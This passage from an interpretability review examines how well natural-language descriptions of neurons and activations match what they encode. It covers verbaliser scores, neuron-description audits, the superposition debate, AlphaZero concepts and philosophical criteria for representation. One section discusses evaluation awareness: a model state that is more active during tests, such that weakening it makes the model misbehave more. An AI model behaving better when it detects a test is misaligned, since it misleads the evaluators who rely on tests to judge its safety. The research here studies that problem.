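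Their argument seems right about what an activation does, but we can still learn something from the score about what an activation contains. If an activation contains information about rabbits, a description that mentions a rabbit should help to rebuild it, so a good score is some evidence that "rabbit" is represented. It is much weaker evidence that the model is planning to end the line with "rabbit", because a model that had only detected a connection with rabbits might produce a similar activation.

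Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran tests in which they deleted single claims, and the results fit this argument. Deleting a false claim increased the error more when the claim was related to the passage than when it was unrelated, as we would expect if the score rewards closeness to the activation. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the tests provide no evidence about claims concerning the model's thinking.

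Šekrst and Geld therefore want an independent check that can refute the description and does not depend on anything the verbaliser could have adapted to during training. The swap of Texas for California qualifies, because a wrong account of the Texas features would probably not have predicted the answer "Sacramento". They also cite a psychology experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the faces, and many participants gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong only because they had a separate record of the choice.

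An independent check also needs inputs that distinguish between possible names for the concept. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that is equally active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It could stand for Texas, for large cities in the southern United States, or for just those three cities. Testing it on Marfa, a small Texan town, and on Atlanta would narrow this down. If the state is active for Marfa but not Atlanta, "Texas" is the best of the three names. If it is active for Atlanta but not Marfa, it probably stands for large southern cities.

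One proposed way to start checking a description takes little effort. The researcher edits the claim about what the activation does and pushes the activation accordingly, as in the experiment with rhymes. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the claim remains unverified. If it does, the researcher can see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

Šekrst and Geld themselves point out a weakness in this check when they discuss the experiment in which "reward" became "penalty". The push carries the meaning of the edited text into the model, which may respond as if the prompt had mentioned a penalty. The change in behaviour shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

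They would accept untested descriptions as hypotheses for exploratory work, as long as claims about what an activation does are kept separate from the words that identify it. For an audit of a model suspected of deception, they want the claim to pass an intervention test. They would also report how often checkable claims are false and treat that rate as a minimum for claims nobody can check. This assumes that false claims about the text are no more common than false claims about the model's thinking, which might be wrong.

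### "The model believes it is being tested"

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracked the difference between tests and real use in the experiments on evaluation awareness by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They object to calling it a belief, because a state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formats would have changed in the same way.

Other inputs would separate these possibilities. The table adds a third one, that the state represents tests as a topic:

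| Input | Belief in being tested | Artificial format | Tests as a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student in an obviously real conversation pastes in a multiple-choice question | Low | High | Low |
| An engineer asks for help with designing an evaluation | Low | Low | High |
| A natural-looking office task contains small signs that the company is invented | High | Low | Low |

There is already a little evidence about the engineer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure flagged only two transcripts of real programming work, and both were conversations about designing tests. This suggests the measure sometimes responds to the topic, although two cases can't show how often. The office task would be the most informative, but interpreting its result requires assuming that the model notices the signs and draws the obvious conclusion. If the measure stayed low, either the measure or that assumption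 could be wrong.

People who use these readings can reasonably reply that they don't need the word "belief". Developers run tests to predict how a model will behave in real use. If some state is more active during tests, and weakening it makes the model misbehave more often, then the tests make the model look safer than it is, whatever the state's correct name is.

A more ambitious reply is that any state that plays the role of a belief is a belief. Suppose the same state becomes active when a prompt looks like a benchmark, when a story is implausible and when someone announces a test, and the model becomes more careful each time. The name "benchmark format" would then be too narrow, and "belief that this is a test" would be a reasonable summary of the three cases.

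The modest reply is convincing, but it leaves out some of what evaluators want to know. The description "a state that was more active in these tests" gives no reason to expect the state to respond to a new test that closely resembles real use. Developers need to know about such tests, and for that they would need the office task and others like it.

### Looking for counterexamples

For ordinary words, researchers can look for counterexamples directly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly chose 300 of the about 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which were among the best available.

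For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. If the description was right, the neuron should have activated on those words and phrases. The researchers also searched a large collection of texts for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the description. When checked by hand, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

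The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated them matched those descriptions. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". One for four-digit years responded to "1959" but not "2003", and one for the names of scientists and artists responded to Einstein but not Stephen Hawking.

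GPT-4's score did not help to find the better descriptions. Among these 300, it had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, which combines the two percentages. All 300 had high scores from GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that the score is useless over its whole range. But a score of 0.9 instead of 0.8 is probably not a good reason to trust a description more.

Huang and colleagues counted any activity above zero, which makes the test strict. Weak activity may hardly matter to the network, and many of the examples outside the descriptions may have produced only weak activity. That might explain some of the 50%, but it can't explain why a neuron for days of the week was inactive on "Thursday".

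The researchers also tested whether the described neurons do what their names suggest. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, setting them to the values they have when the model reads "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. They selected neurons at random, by GPT-4's descriptions, or by how closely the neurons' activity followed the relevant words.

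Neurons selected by description did no better than random ones on most tasks, except for those described as responding to numbers. Neurons selected by their activity had far larger effects, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the total effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. That alone doesn't count against the descriptions, because a task may depend on hundreds of neurons. But the random groups contained just as many neurons, so this doesn't explain why the descriptions were no better than chance.

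Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in the full collection contain the phrase "related to". A neuron described as responding to "mentions of pizza and related food items" might be expected to respond to lasagne, mozzarella, both or neither. Such a description doesn't define a concept in the sense used here, because it doesn't specify which inputs it covers.

Later studies report lower error rates, though on easier tests. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and then used each description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was wrong 39.5% of the time for neurons from an ordinary model. The error rate was 13.4% for neurons from a model that predicted text equally well but in which only a few neurons could be active at a time.

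In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

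These results are impressive, but random text seldom contains the cases that would show which of several plausible names is right. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second use connected with tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would miss this use and still do very well against random text and on newly written passages about Colorado.

Human labels from another source provide a harder test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their effects on the output, then used the selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The names were evidently good enough to find relevant neurons but not to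 replace the labels.

### What counts as one job

The older results fit a common theory, called superposition, that networks have too few neurons for all their concepts, so each neuron represents several unrelated ones. If so, no short name could be right for most neurons. Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's neuron descriptions and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this theory in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

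The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with how much weak activity one includes and how broadly one defines a job. Cammarata allows a main job to have related offshoots. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", and during training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

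A neuron with one job in this sense may still have no accurate short name. For example, "contains 'iy'" doesn't fit "do it yourself", and "about home repairs" doesn't fit most words containing "iy". Cammarata mainly claims that the things a neuron responds to are coherent, meaning that they are connected for understandable reasons, but people can find a group of inputs coherent and still give it the wrong name.

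Cammarata compares the 90% with two results from 2023. Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. OpenAI found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both studies used different models and criteria, so the criteria may explain part of the increase. A better comparison would apply the same criteria to random directions in the same model. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline in their companion paper.

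Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the model's computation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it didn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap looked for such effects with the J-lens, a tool that expresses a neuron's output as words. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The logit lens is a simpler, related tool. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, it skips the remaining layers and shows which word the model would produce from an intermediate activation.

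The 1% refers to single occasions on which a neuron was active, and it concerns outputs, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one job. The "John" neuron has a clear output, but anyone who uses it to detect religious text will also pick up text about password crackers. Although "makes 'John' more likely" is a good name for what the neuron does, it doesn't reliably indicate what a passage is about.

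The choice of model may matter too. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected subnetworks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in such subnetworks respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary models, but Cammarata found the two types of model roughly similar.

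*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The reply defers Cammarata's 90% to a later, separate study, so these numbers don't show whether most neurons have one job. But even correct names would be of limited use, because nobody can explain a prediction by reading 286,000 of them.

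### Concepts without a word

Some of a network's concepts may have no name in any language. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts that seemed to go beyond what human players know and found positions typical of each. They then showed these positions to four top grandmasters, who all improved at solving them.

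This approach avoids having to choose a word. A concept that people can learn from examples is also more likely than a random direction to be real and usable. But four people are a small sample. If each grandmaster had an even chance of doing better on a second set of positions by luck, all four would improve one time in 16. Practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style could also improve their results. A comparison with grandmasters who studied equally strong AlphaZero moves from unrelated positions would show how much the particular concepts contributed.

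Even if the grandmasters improved a lot, we would not know what they had learned. Suppose the best move in every position for one concept both gives up a pawn and opens a line for a rook. One player might learn to give up pawns and another to open lines, and both would solve new positions of the same kind. To tell which idea a player had learned, we would need positions in which only one of them leads to the best move, as with the basketballs.

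Freiesleben distinguishes two roles of a concept. Someone who has a concept can decide fairly reliably what falls under it, and can use it to do certain things. Solving positions tests whether the grandmasters can use the concept. To test whether they can tell what falls under it, researchers could mix positions in which AlphaZero's concept is strongly active with positions in which it is not, and ask the grandmasters to sort them. This test would need no human labels, because the network's own activations would provide the correct answers.

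Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, a concept from AlphaZero would become human once a grandmaster could explain it to another player, not just solve the positions.

### When a network represents a concept

Freiesleben, a philosopher, proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Researchers can test both conditions because Freiesleben considers only what concepts do, leaving aside what they are.

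By this standard, Freiesleben finds the evidence for single neurons and channels weak. NetDissect accepted an overlap of only 4% between a unit's active area and a marked object, and even its best published examples reached only about 30%. In one ResNet, it linked up to 37 units to "airplane". Follow-up work found that removing units lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference.

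That conclusion is doubtful because, if 37 units do the same work, the network can still function after losing any one of them but may fail completely after losing them all. The condition about removal should therefore apply to groups as well as to single units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests groups by removing them, and separately by removing all the other neurons in the same layers. For one common linguistic pattern, six neurons plus four that are always active were enough to preserve most of the model's prediction. Many other prompts had no such group.

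Freiesleben's conditions can't show which of two concepts' names is right if researchers check them only where the two concepts occur together. In the original basketball pictures, the probe's direction is active whenever there is a basketball, and removing the direction removes the score for "basketball game". Both conditions hold equally well for "basketball" and "orange" because the basketballs in those pictures are orange.

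Another philosopher, Boge, whose view Freiesleben summarises, would probably say that the network has only a proxy for the concept. A proxy can replace the concept in certain contexts but lacks its meaning and its connections with other concepts. "Orange" can stand in for "basketball" in a sports hall, but not on a road with traffic cones. This account describes the error well but gives no clear boundary between a very good proxy and the real concept. People also misjudge unusual cases, and a child who calls every orange ball a basketball has learned at least part of what the word means.
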